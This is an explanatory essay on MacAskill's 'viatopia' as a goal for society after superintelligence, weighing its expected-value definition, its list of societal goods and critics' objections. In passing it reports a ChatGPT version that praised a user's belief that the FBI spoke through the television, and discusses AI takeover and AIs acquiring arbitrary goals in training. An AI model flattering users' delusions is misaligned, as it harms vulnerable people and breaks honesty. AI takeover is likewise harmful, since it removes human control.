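# Is William MacAskill's "viatopia" too vague to guide action after superintelligence?

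## What does MacAskill mean by viatopia?

Viatopia is a proposed goal for society during the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across all cognitive domains. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word for an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources, and now works at the research organisation Forethought. Under his proposal, people can leave open what the ideal society is while they work towards a position from which they could answer that question and act on the answer. The obvious objection is that such an open goal can't guide action. Only a few people have debated this publicly, mostly in one podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character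 matters even more than you think* (2026), and in the comment thread under MacAskill's essay on the concept.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, begins by observing that some of the biggest companies in the world are racing to build superintelligence, yet hardly anyone has described a good world after it. Company leaders do name benefits, such as cured diseases, abundance and better schooling. MacAskill thinks these fall well short of a vision, because the technology would transform society and not just make the present one richer and healthier. A year earlier, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the picture of how humans and trillions of AI beings might live together was "just a void", and that he, a moral philosopher, had no clue how to fill it.

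### From three conditions to a formula

The word "viatopia" is older than the essay, and its meaning has shifted. After MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum asked what future the movement's critics wanted, given how often they called it techno-utopian. MacAskill replied in a comment that people in the movement should state their own visions more clearly. He wrote that critics had read the book as a push for one narrow future, when its main aim was to keep options open and make moral progress.

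He then sketched two visions. Under "utopia for everyone", environmentalists, libertarians, hedonists and lovers of knowledge would each build the society they wanted, assuming future wealth would be enough for all of them. The other was a "procedural vision", a waypoint with three conditions: an end to obvious and grievous harms such as war and unnecessary suffering, a very low level of existential risk, and a deliberative process for humanity as a whole, so that moral progress comes before irreversible steps like settling space. He suggested calling this second vision "viatopia" or "optiotopia", but complained that both names mix Latin with Greek and asked for better ones.

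In that comment, the three conditions defined viatopia, but by August 2025 MacAskill was treating them only as likely features of it. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, describes viatopia as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. He writes that such a state would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral points of view, many futures still open, and thoughtful, reflective ways of making major decisions. The series calls getting closer to viatopia the key priority in the world today, but leaves the subject for later.

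That October, Forethought's short post *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* discussed how a society might reach viatopia. A country leading in AI could start by pausing frontier development for just a month. If its leaders then saw that they needed longer, they could keep extending the pause until they had reflected as much as the decisions required. The essay of 7 January 2026 then gave a numerical definition in a footnote and moved the features into a list of illustrations.

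The first condition in the forum comment was ending war and needless suffering. The 2026 essay has no equivalent condition, and the closest it lists is the ability to avoid war. A society that tolerated serious present harms could now qualify as a viatopia if its long-run prospects were good enough. "Utopia for everyone" was originally an alternative to viatopia, but the 2026 essay counts closely related ideas among the forms that viatopia might take.

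### Neither blueprint nor repair list

MacAskill places viatopia between two other approaches. One is utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal end-state for society and aim straight at it. He objects that thinkers from Plato's *Republic* onwards have described perfect societies that later readers found appalling, and he sees no reason why a utopia designed today would fare better. Atrocities committed in the name of utopias also count against the approach, but the argument needs only the premise that moral knowledge will keep improving.

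Protopianism, a label from the futurist Kevin Kelly, is the opposite extreme. Its followers solve the most urgent problems one by one, without an overall picture of where society should go. Karl Popper had earlier called this "piecemeal engineering", and MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes whatever small step leads upwards from the present spot without searching for the highest hill. He finds much to like in protopianism, but worries that superintelligence will bring many enormous problems at once and that somebody will have to rank them. For example, society would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He argues that protopianism either offers no ranking or favours short-term gains over the long run.

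Viatopia is meant to provide a direction without specifying a destination. MacAskill compares the situation to that of adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to head for higher ground so they can survey the terrain. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can see the point of a good education. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that some positions are better than others for nearly every traveller, whatever the destination.

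The best-known candidate for such a position is the long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what is good before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted the idea for years, and MacAskill now treats it as one proposal for what viatopia would look like. He no longer assumes that the period must be long, since superintelligence might help people do the thinking in much less time.

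Other candidates involve no collective deliberation. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" is a world of many communities, each pursuing its own ideal. Anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. The blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar, and so is the "morally exploratory world" of *What We Owe the Future*, in which people's free choices among societies let the best ones win out over time. Viatopia can cover both these arrangements and worldwide deliberation about ethics because its 2026 definition identifies societies by their prospects and leaves their institutions open.

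### The fifty per cent threshold

In the footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so only one future in ten thousand would be better. The probabilities are the degrees of belief (credences) that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would hold.

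That 50% is odd given the phrase "near-best". *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the part of the *Better Futures* series which argues that a great future is a narrow target, reserves "near-best" for a future with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. It calls a future with at least 50% "mostly-great". The 90% applies to a single future, while the footnote's 50% applies to an average over all the futures that might still follow. A society can therefore meet the footnote's threshold with only a moderate chance of a near-best future, or no chance at all.

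On an illustrative scale where the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a near-best future is worth at least 90, and a viatopia must have an expected value of at least 50.

| Prospects of the society | Expected value | Chance of a near-best future | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 5 | 56 | 60% | Yes |
| 55 for certain | 55 | 0% | Yes |
| 60% chance of 95, 40% chance of −50 | 37 | 60% | No |
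| A sole ruler: 55% chance of 95, otherwise 0 | 52.25 | 55% | Yes |

The society in the first row fits the ordinary meaning of "on track". The society in the second row passes even though it doesn't fit that meaning, since it is certain to reach a future barely half as good as it could be. In the third row, the good outcome is better than in the first and just as likely, but the society fails because its bad outcome is worse than extinction and drags the average down. With those two outcomes, it would need about a 69% chance of the good one to qualify. The sole ruler passes although nobody else has any say and no options remain open. The formula has no term for openness, so openness counts only to the extent that it improves the odds.

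The threshold is still strict. To compare the value of survival with that of a better future, MacAskill uses an 80% chance that humanity avoids near-term catastrophe and a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one if it does. He says figures like these are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives today's world a score of about 8 on the same scale. Removing every risk of extinction or AI takeover would raise the score to 10. Even with survival guaranteed, the average surviving future would have to be five times as good as he expects before the world counted as a viatopia.

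MacAskill wants the concept to work for people who reject consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its results. He first accommodates them by defining an outcome as a society's whole history, so that how a future came about can affect its value. Someone who holds that no future can be near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about must then value the ruler's success in the fourth row at less than 90. The expected value drops below 49.5, and the ruler's society fails. This definition helps only narrowly, since a more reliable ruler, with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 85, would score 51 and pass.

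Other moral views need a different definition. For philosophers who deny that value comes in amounts that can be averaged, MacAskill suggests defining viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. For those who reject impartial value entirely, he would compare states of society by their expected choiceworthiness, roughly the strength of the reasons for choosing each. He describes such changes as minor departures, but the first looks larger than that. If "very high" means anything above 60%, the first alternative definition disqualifies all four societies in the table, including the three that pass the main test. It is also closer to the plain phrase "on track for a near-best future" than the main definition is.

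Each part of the formula is clear, but the formula is hard to apply. A user would need a probability distribution over entire histories of civilisation, accurate enough at the top to locate the best ten-thousandth. The observer who supplies the credences is hypothetical, and the footnote doesn't specify how much this observer knows. If the observer knew enough to foresee events, their credences would be near 0 or 1, and the definition would reduce to whether the future will in fact turn out at least half as good as it could be. The scale of value is also unspecified, so two people who agree on every forecast could reach opposite verdicts on the same society because they disagree about whether a larger population makes a future better.

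### The provisional list

Readers who want something more concrete tend to focus on the essay's list, and some treat it as the definition. SummaryBot, the EA Forum's automatic summariser, commented under the essay that viatopia is a state that "preserves optionality, safety, and collective wisdom", which are all items from the list. But the sole-ruler case in the table passes the formal test even though it offers no optionality.

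The list has two halves. For the first, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls the notion of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. Societal primary goods are the counterpart for a whole society, useful to it whatever future its people are aiming for. He suggests five:

- material abundance
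- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all five and still drift, so the second half consists of conditions that help it to steer:

- optionality, which means keeping a wide variety of futures possible
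- people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
- collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time
- decision-making processes that help people to realise what they value as fully as possible
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures

MacAskill links the list to the formula with a causal hypothesis. He expects a society with these features to have a high expected value, presumably because reflection and bargaining would bring its people to a good future. If people reflected freely but reached very different views, and then failed to strike deals, a society with every item on the list could still fall short of 50.

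The list is the more useful of the two as a guide to action. A government can find out whether it coordinates better with its rivals than it did ten years ago, and it can at least try to estimate whether catastrophic risk has fallen. But the items have no weights, and some conflict. Stability protects the steering structures by ruling out futures that optionality would keep open. Faster AI development might bring abundance sooner but also raise catastrophic risk, which is the same tradeoff that MacAskill says protopianism cannot settle.

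The essay also doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, as forum commenter David Mathers noticed, although avoiding such concentration is plausibly part of reaching a good destination. The omission is very unlikely to reflect MacAskill's considered view, since *Better Futures* includes preventing autocracy among its practical proposals. He presents the list as a provisional illustration of what viatopia might look like, and gives no rule for what else belongs on it or how to trade one item off against another.

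## Does aiming for viatopia change any decision?

Even an exact definition of viatopia might not make it useful as advice. Anyone who wants a good future presumably also wants society to reach a state from which a good future is likely, so "aim for viatopia" may add nothing to "aim for a good future". Rob Wiblin raised this worry when he interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours in February 2026 (the episode came out in April), asking whether the notion was "slightly vacuous", trivially obvious and no help in getting there. MacAskill conceded that viatopia is "not the most substantive thing" and said he means it as a framework for organising thought. But he denied that it is wholly trivial, because he thinks it leads to different recommendations from utopianism and protopianism, especially during the transition to superintelligence.

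A month before the interview, an EA Forum user called Simon commented under MacAskill's essay, asking for examples where viatopians and protopians would act differently. He pointed out that protopians would plausibly work on the societal primary goods anyway. Toby Ord replied to Simon's remarks on markets, but nobody in the thread addressed his request for examples.

It is hard to tell whether aiming for viatopia changes any decision. War, poverty and pandemics are urgent problems on almost any list, so a protopian already has reasons to pursue peace, abundance and low catastrophic risk. Protopians and viatopians are more likely to differ over the conditions for steering, such as collective moral deliberation, since few people would call its absence an emergency. They might also rank problems differently when they can't solve them all at once.

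### An AI with a favourite moral theory

MacAskill's first example is a utopian one, in which someone confident in classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, might build an AI to maximize happiness and hand society over to it. People who hold other moral theories could do the same. MacAskill thinks this would be very bad from a viatopian perspective, for the same reason he distrusts utopian blueprints.

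Viatopians and utopians can therefore disagree about a real choice. But Simon asked about protopians, and they would refuse the handover too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time so that they could see the effects and readjust. Giving an AI permanent control of society would leave almost no room to readjust.

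The formal definition of viatopia doesn't rule out the handover either. A society run by a utilitarian AI would count as a viatopia, as one under a sole ruler can, if it had a good enough chance of reaching a near-best future. MacAskill's objection depends on the further premise that nobody should now be so confident in one moral theory. A utopian who accepted that premise would have to drop the plan even without the concept of viatopia.

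Elsewhere in the interview, MacAskill discusses a less extreme choice that AI developers already face. They can build an AI that only follows instructions or give it some aims of its own. MacAskill grants that an AI without aims may be safer, since it has no bad aims to act on. However, he suspects that such an AI might pick up an arbitrary goal during training, and that developers might do better to supply a broad, harmless one first. His example of such a goal is a world in which many people hold power, AIs aren't in charge and people can reflect.

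MacAskill doesn't use the word "viatopia" at that point, but the aim resembles his list of conditions for steering and is much more specific than "make the future good". A protopian has no obvious reason to prefer that aim to plain obedience. This example supports the concept better than the utilitarian handover does, although he says that only evidence can settle which kind of AI is safer.

### Faster cures or a safer transition

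MacAskill's second example does concern protopianism. He imagines someone who sees 100 million people dying every year, expects AI to make those deaths preventable, and concludes that society should reach that point as quickly as possible. But moving faster may also raise the risk of existential catastrophe. A viatopian might accept slower medical progress to lower the risk of lock-in, meaning a decision or event that fixes values or power for a very long time.

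MacAskill's figure of 100 million deaths a year is too high. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) puts the worldwide total at 61 million in 2023. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date, gives 63 million for 2025, and MacAskill's figure is nearly 60% above that.

The difference makes delay look more harmful than it is. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. A year's delay would then mean 63 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the population. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. With MacAskill's figure, it would have to cut the chance by more than 1.2 points.

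This calculation is crude, but it weighs cures against catastrophe without reference to viatopia or future generations. Wiblin made a similar point in the interview, saying that if AI might kill everyone in the near term, that is also a near-term problem, though perhaps a harder one to evaluate because it involves probabilities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the tradeoff in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and allows for progress in safety and differences in quality of life. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The crude calculation helps explain why. A year's wait is worthwhile only if the risk falls enough during that year, so a large risk that hardly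 shrinks gives little reason to wait. Bostrom considers only existing people to see what that moral stance implies, and doesn't claim that it is the correct one.

Someone who also counts all later generations would wait a year for a far smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Counting them can therefore change the choice between speed and safety, but the reason is concern for the long-term future, which people can have without the concept of viatopia.

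Bostrom and MacAskill give fairly similar practical advice on timing. For many of his models' settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This recommendation is in the abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). MacAskill also opposes the pauses that campaigners want now, but would slow down or even pause once AI can automate AI research.

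### Can a protopian rank problems?

When Wiblin raised near-term extinction, MacAskill replied that the risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives people no way to judge one problem much more important than another. The second claim is wrong about Popper, whose piecemeal engineering MacAskill treats as the same approach. Popper told reformers to fight society's "greatest and most urgent evils", a passage Alexander (2024) quotes while criticising him in *We can work it out*. Popper also explained what makes an evil urgent, arguing in his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence* that public policy should concentrate on human misery and leave happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree fairly easily on the worst evils, because they experience poverty, war and disease every day.

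Popper also considered harms that had not yet happened. Near the start of the same essay, he warns that new weapons may destroy civilisation, perhaps within ten years of the Second World War. Later he defends the ideal of an international court and police force to suppress aggression between states. A follower of Popper could treat the danger from AI in much the same way.

Popper's ranking would still differ from MacAskill's. He wrote, "No generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He could have supported slowing AI development to protect people alive now, but presumably not if the delay meant they had to give up cures so that their descendants could have a wonderful future. And someone who ranks problems by misery has little reason to object to a comfortable future that falls far short of what people could have achieved.

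This suggests a better answer to Simon than the one MacAskill gave. The two approaches recommend different actions when society might lose a great good but nobody is yet suffering from the loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives some examples. Governments could temporarily ban settling space or acquiring resources there, or write major treaties to expire unless renewed. Such measures would relieve very little misery today, so a follower of Popper would give them low priority, but a viatopian would have a strong reason to support them because they keep options open.

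Alexander's own criticism of Popper is that problems interact, so solving them separately can leave society stuck. Like MacAskill, he compares piecemeal reform to hill-climbing. He argues that reformers who only step uphill will usually end up on a minor peak and would have to go down first to reach a higher one. This argument supports MacAskill's dissatisfaction with protopianism better than his claim about ranking does. If faster AI development brings both cures and new dangers, a sensible policy has to account for both.

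But Alexander's remedy is more modest than viatopia. Under what he calls "multifaceted social engineering", reformers work on connected problems together and accept some temporary losses. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's postwar reforms in Britain. Both governments had a vision of the society they wanted and didn't need a view about how good the best feasible future could be.

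### Whether to build superintelligence now

The most consequential decision may be whether to build superintelligence soon at all. On the day the essay appeared, forum user Tristan Katz complained that a "positive vision" was the wrong framing for a transition with such immense risks. Katz believed MacAskill agreed about the risks, and argued that if so, the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people could make it safe. He said any positive vision should carry an explicit warning that it describes a future people should be trying to avoid.

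Katz compared the situation to the period just before the development of nuclear power and the bomb. It might have been reasonable to think about a good nuclear future if the technology seemed likely to arrive anyway. But describing that future without adding that delay was best could have misled people.

Jonas Hallgren, another forum user, replied that the argument assumes people can stop or slow the technology. Hallgren also thought that positive visions motivate people better than prohibitions, since it is easier to act when you can picture what you are working towards. Hallgren guessed that MacAskill's actual reason for offering one was probably a judgement about the value of improving the future compared with reducing existential risk.

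The first reply only partly meets the objection, because Katz had already allowed for planning in case the technology arrives anyway. The second is awkward for viatopia because Hallgren advised offering people a specific thing to do instead, and MacAskill deliberately leaves his target unspecific. As for the third, even if improving the future is worth more than reducing existential risk, people still need to know whether delay would help improve it.

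MacAskill didn't reply to Katz in the thread, but in the interview he explained his view of pausing. He thinks a ban on new training runs would be counterproductive now, because less scrupulous companies would catch up with the few at the frontier. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips during the ban, so progress could suddenly be faster than before if one of them broke it. He would rather slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, which he expects to be the fastest and most dangerous period. By then, researchers could use AI to help with safety work and could study systems just short of the most dangerous ones.

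MacAskill sees more promise in limiting the growth of computing power than in banning training, but would put most effort into less demanding measures. For instance, the US government could require every frontier company to state what its AI is meant to do and provide strong evidence that the model behaves as stated.

None of these arguments depends on viatopia. They concern chips, competitors and what governments are likely to agree to, so Katz could accept viatopia as the goal and still want to delay superintelligence now. Other goals have the same limit. Two people who both want to prevent a war can disagree about whether to arm or disarm. Still, MacAskill presents the choice between accelerating AI and slowing it down as one that protopianism can't settle, and viatopia can't settle it alone either.

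### Why a threshold doesn't rank options

Following the advice to move towards viatopia can lead people to choose the worse of two policies, even when they agree on all the probabilities. To use invented numbers, suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society that reaches viatopia is worth 60, and one that fails to reach it is worth 10. With no new policy, the chance of viatopia is 20%. Policy X raises that chance to 25%. Policy Y leaves it at 20% but raises the value of failure to 15. The advice favours X, but Y has the higher expected value, at 24 compared with 22.5.

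| Option | Chance of viatopia | Value of viatopia | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 20% | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy X | 25% | 60 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Policy Y | 20% | 60 | 15 | 24 |

If *p* is the chance of viatopia, *V* its value and *F* the value of failure, the expected value is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Policy X raises *p* by 0.05, which adds 0.05 × (60 − 10) = 2.5. Policy Y raises *F* from 10 to 15, which adds 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 4. Somebody who wants the best chance of viatopia will choose X, although Y has the higher expected value. Y would beat X if it raised the value of failure by more than 3.125 points, because failure is four times as likely as success.

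MacAskill himself recommends something like policy Y. One of his reasons for working on AI character is that it could affect how good the world would be if AI took over. Some of the goals a misaligned AI could have are worse than others. Making the worst ones less likely could be very valuable, even though it might not raise the chance of reaching viatopia.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi also criticise a threshold rule, Bostrom's "Maxipok". This rule of thumb tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from such attacks from 1% to 0%, but would also make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving civilisation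 would be worth 100 without the government, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because its recommendation does not depend on how good a surviving civilisation is.

MacAskill can't easily defend a viatopia threshold by assuming that every likely future is either nearly worthless or extremely good, and that no policy could produce anything in between. That assumption would support a rule of maximising the chance of viatopia, since there would be no useful way to make failure less bad. Maxipok would also do little harm if it were true. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the assumption, partly on the grounds that different groups may divide up the future's resources, which could leave the whole partly good.

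Since MacAskill defines viatopia by expected value, he could reply that a society might move towards it whenever the expected value of its future rises, and that "moving towards viatopia" never meant maximising the chance of reaching a threshold. On that reading, policy Y is the bigger step, and following the advice no longer leads to the wrong policy. But the advice is then only to raise the expected value of the future, which both Bostrom's critics and his defenders could have recommended before MacAskill coined the word.

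## Is a viatopia easier to recognise than a utopia?

Anyone who wants to improve society's prospects has to know which kinds of society have good ones. MacAskill distrusts utopian designs because so many of them later looked appalling. On 8 January 2026, forum user David Mathers commented under MacAskill's essay to ask why designs for a viatopia should turn out any better. The argument has three steps:

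1. People are bad at saying what a utopia would look like.
2. Nobody has given a reason to think that they are better at saying what a viatopia would look like.
3. If they are just as bad at it, switching from one target to the other is useless, and if they are worse, switching is harmful.

MacAskill himself says that people are bad at describing utopias, so a reply has to explain why viatopias are easier to recognise, and nobody in the thread did.

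Mathers is right if people use the formal definition. To apply it, they would need to know how good the possible outcomes are, and utopians have got that wrong.

History also gives Mathers some support. Karl Marx expected the "dictatorship of the proletariat" to be a temporary stage on the way to a classless society, but no state founded in its name ever became classless. Marx's followers misjudged the waystation as well as the destination. MacAskill could reply that they designed their waystation for one destination, whereas a viatopia should be useful for many.

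### Goods for every destination

The best answer to Mathers is that some things help wherever society is going. Someone who is lost can see the use of high ground, and a parent can see the use of a good education, without knowing what comes next. But they know this partly because both have helped other people before. Nobody has seen a civilisation reach a near-best future, so the case for MacAskill's societal primary goods has to rest on argument.

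Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, made a similar argument about individuals. He imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their talents, their social position and even their idea of a good life. To give them a basis for choosing, he assumed that they would want more primary goods rather than fewer. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that this is a strong assumption, because it requires that nobody could have a more important aim that conflicts with getting more of these goods.

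Critics soon described people with such aims. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that a socialist could not accept a society based on a preference for more wealth. The same year, Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods favour individualists over people whose idea of a good life depends on their relations with others.

Kis illustrates the bias with two societies that both protect basic rights. One has private property, markets and associations that people can join or leave. In the other, people have overlapping claims to property, owe open-ended duties to relatives and neighbours, and belong to communities from birth. Rawls's list favours the first, partly because markets are more likely to raise incomes.

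The same doubt applies to material abundance and gains from trade, two of MacAskill's societal goods. If a society's wealth came from markets that had already weakened people's ties to one another, the society could not get its old way of life back by giving the money away. This possibility weakens a defender's reply that a society is free to have wealth and not use it.

Adrian Piper, who summarises Schwartz and Nagel in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, points out that both objections treat the people behind the veil as the same people who later live in the society. A defender of Rawls might deny this, since the veil is only a thought experiment. MacAskill can't give this reply, because a real society would have to acquire the goods and then live with the effects.

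Liberals have other replies. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberal states favour individualistic ways of life, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. Rawls revised his account after criticism. In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, so the list depends on a moral ideal of citizenship. A similar revision would be awkward for MacAskill, because an ideal of what a society should be is already part of a utopia.

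Still, MacAskill only needs goods that improve society's prospects on average, even if they don't serve all ways of life equally. Low catastrophic risk does well by this standard, since almost any aim requires somebody to survive and pursue it. So does the ability to avoid war. Abundance and technological capability are less certain to meet it, because they also help people with terrible aims. This partly answers Mathers's question. People can recognise some features of a good waystation, but they can't tell from those features whether a society is on track for a near-best future.

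### Who decides which arguments are better?

The societal goods might keep humanity alive and make it rich, but a viatopia also has to guide it towards a good future. MacAskill's conditions for this include that people reflect on their values and that better arguments win out over time. On 12 January, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI, objected to both.

Dai first argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A utilitarian may think a calculation settles a question on which a religious believer would consult scripture, and anyone who designs a deliberation for both has to decide what counts as a good reason. Dai also thought that the vast majority of people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. A reader of MacAskill's essay on Forethought's newsletter was similarly pessimistic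 and called the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself".

Dai expected AI to make matters worse, or at least not sufficiently better. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gives an example of how it could make them worse, recalling a version of ChatGPT that congratulated users on their insight when they wrote that the FBI was talking to them through the television. He worries that companies will fix such extreme cases but leave AIs that reinforce people's existing political biases and ethical views.

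MacAskill would like AIs to help people reflect on their values without telling them that, say, Kantianism is true. But the AIs' developers would have to decide what good reflection is. Dai thinks this requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to settle philosophical questions, and an answer so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

Even that might not be enough, because Dai thinks morality is in large part a status game. People adopt moral views partly to gain standing with others, and they lose standing if they admit it, so the problem rarely comes up in discussion. People can accept an argument because supporting it makes them look good. Abundance wouldn't solve this either, since one person can rise in status only if another falls.

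Dai developed these worries in July 2026 in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, arguing that humans are too flawed to build superintelligence and should first go through a long process of self-correction, which may not succeed. When a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, suggested that viatopia complemented this idea well, Dai replied that MacAskill's concept is explicitly about society after superintelligence. If Dai is right, people would have to fix most of their flaws before they could safely reach the period that viatopia describes.

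Toby Ord replied that he agreed with much of this and saw the long reflection and Dai's self-correction as parts of the same thing. But he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. He was more hopeful because humanity has made moral progress over three thousand years, often with only a few isolated people free to think about such questions. If people removed the traps and allowed enough time, ideally thousands of years, he thought they should succeed.

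Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the moral progress was real. They argued that machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, that cameras made it more rewarding to look kind in public, and that people who say they oppose cruelty to animals keep paying for it. If so, past progress is little evidence that deliberation works.

Dai asks for more agreement than viatopia strictly needs. Its formal definition requires only good enough prospects, and MacAskill hopes that groups with different values could trade even if they never agree. But the people who design the deliberation still need a way to tell whether a change in moral opinion is an improvement, and Dai is right that there is no widely accepted way to do this.

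### What the Constitutional Convention settled

People might get around this problem by agreeing on a procedure instead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin compared viatopia to the founding of a country whose citizens don't yet know what laws they want but can agree to hold a constitutional convention. MacAskill thought this was a great analogy and cited the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where, as he remembered it, about 40 people debated for three months. He admired the delegates for locking in a system that left room for experiment, free debate and later change.

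The example counts against both Mathers and Dai. The delegates did not first settle what makes a moral argument good, yet they designed a political system that has lasted for more than two centuries. Charbel Raphael, who commented on viatopia on the EA Forum, similarly argues that the UN Charter created "alignment without uniformity".

But the delegates settled some questions about ends instead of leaving them to later generations. They counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholding states more power. They also stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake in these decisions, were not represented at the Convention.

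This matters because of the distinction Kis draws between compromise and consensus. In a compromise, people with conflicting interests make a deal whose terms depend on each side's bargaining power. In a consensus, people share an aim or have compatible aims. Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice unless the starting conditions were fair: "To each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". The Convention's terms on slavery were a compromise of this kind.

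People also can't make the starting conditions fair just by agreeing on them. Rawls saw that they would need a second contract to set the rules for the first, a third for the second, and so on without end. The American states already had governments that could send delegates, but humanity has no comparable body that everyone accepts. People would have to decide who gets a seat, including whether any AIs do, before a convention could settle anything.

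The analogy also fails because a constitution can succeed if people with different aims manage to live under it, whereas a viatopia has to give them good odds of a near-best future. People might happily accept a procedure that leads to a mediocre future. Americans could also correct some of the Convention's mistakes, though it took a civil war to end slavery. After superintelligence, a bad founding decision might be impossible to reverse.

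### Open options and bad choosers

The economist Robin Hanson argues against the long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He says irreversible change is common because many small choices push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would, he argues, require something that deserved the name "world government". He also warns that people would get used to a static society, and that a small group could keep the arrangement going forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

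Ord calls this a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over, and that they were concerned with radical steps such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. The passages Hanson quotes support Ord, since they include his guess that humanity would need only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints". Ord can therefore answer the charge that everything would have to stop. But if ordinary change continues, people's values will change with it, and by the time anyone decides, those values may have drifted a long way without any reflection.

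Hanson's criticism applies less to viatopia, because the period could be short if superintelligence speeds up the thinking. A shorter period leaves less time for drift, but relying on AI to shorten it makes the outcome depend on AI being good at philosophy, which Dai doubts.

Another criticism of the long reflection applies more directly to viatopia. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space settlement, which are the very decisions people were supposed to postpone. MacAskill's list includes both very low catastrophic risk and a wide variety of possible futures, so a viatopia would face the same conflict. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that holding back too much is also dangerous, because restrictions on physical progress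 could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

Even if people could keep every option open, waiting would help only if later generations chose better than people today would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 90, a bad one is worth 10, and people today would pick the good one 40% of the time. Choosing now then has an expected value of 42. Waiting raises this to 58 if later generations would pick the good future 60% of the time, but lowers it to 34 if they would pick it only 30% of the time. In general, waiting adds (*r* − *q*)(*G* − *B*), where *q* and *r* are the chances that present and later people choose well, and *G* and *B* are the values of the good and bad futures. Waiting also has to be safe enough. In the 60% case, a chance of about 28% of losing everything in the meantime, an outcome worth 0, would cancel the gain.

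In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gives several reasons why later people might choose badly. They may not want to reflect, or may reflect well but start from bad intuitions. They could also use technology to shield themselves from arguments that threaten their faith or ideology. He thinks the most likely failure is that they accept the right arguments and do nothing, as many people now do with the arguments for vegetarianism or giving to charity.

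Keeping options open is worth least when people's values go wrong, because a cruel movement that came to power would have more ways to be cruel. If every option stays open, the worst futures remain possible too. A society could close off some of them in advance, for instance by making it hard for one person to seize total power. To do that, people need only recognise a few terrible outcomes, which is much easier than describing either a utopia or a viatopia.

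## How far have the details been filled in?

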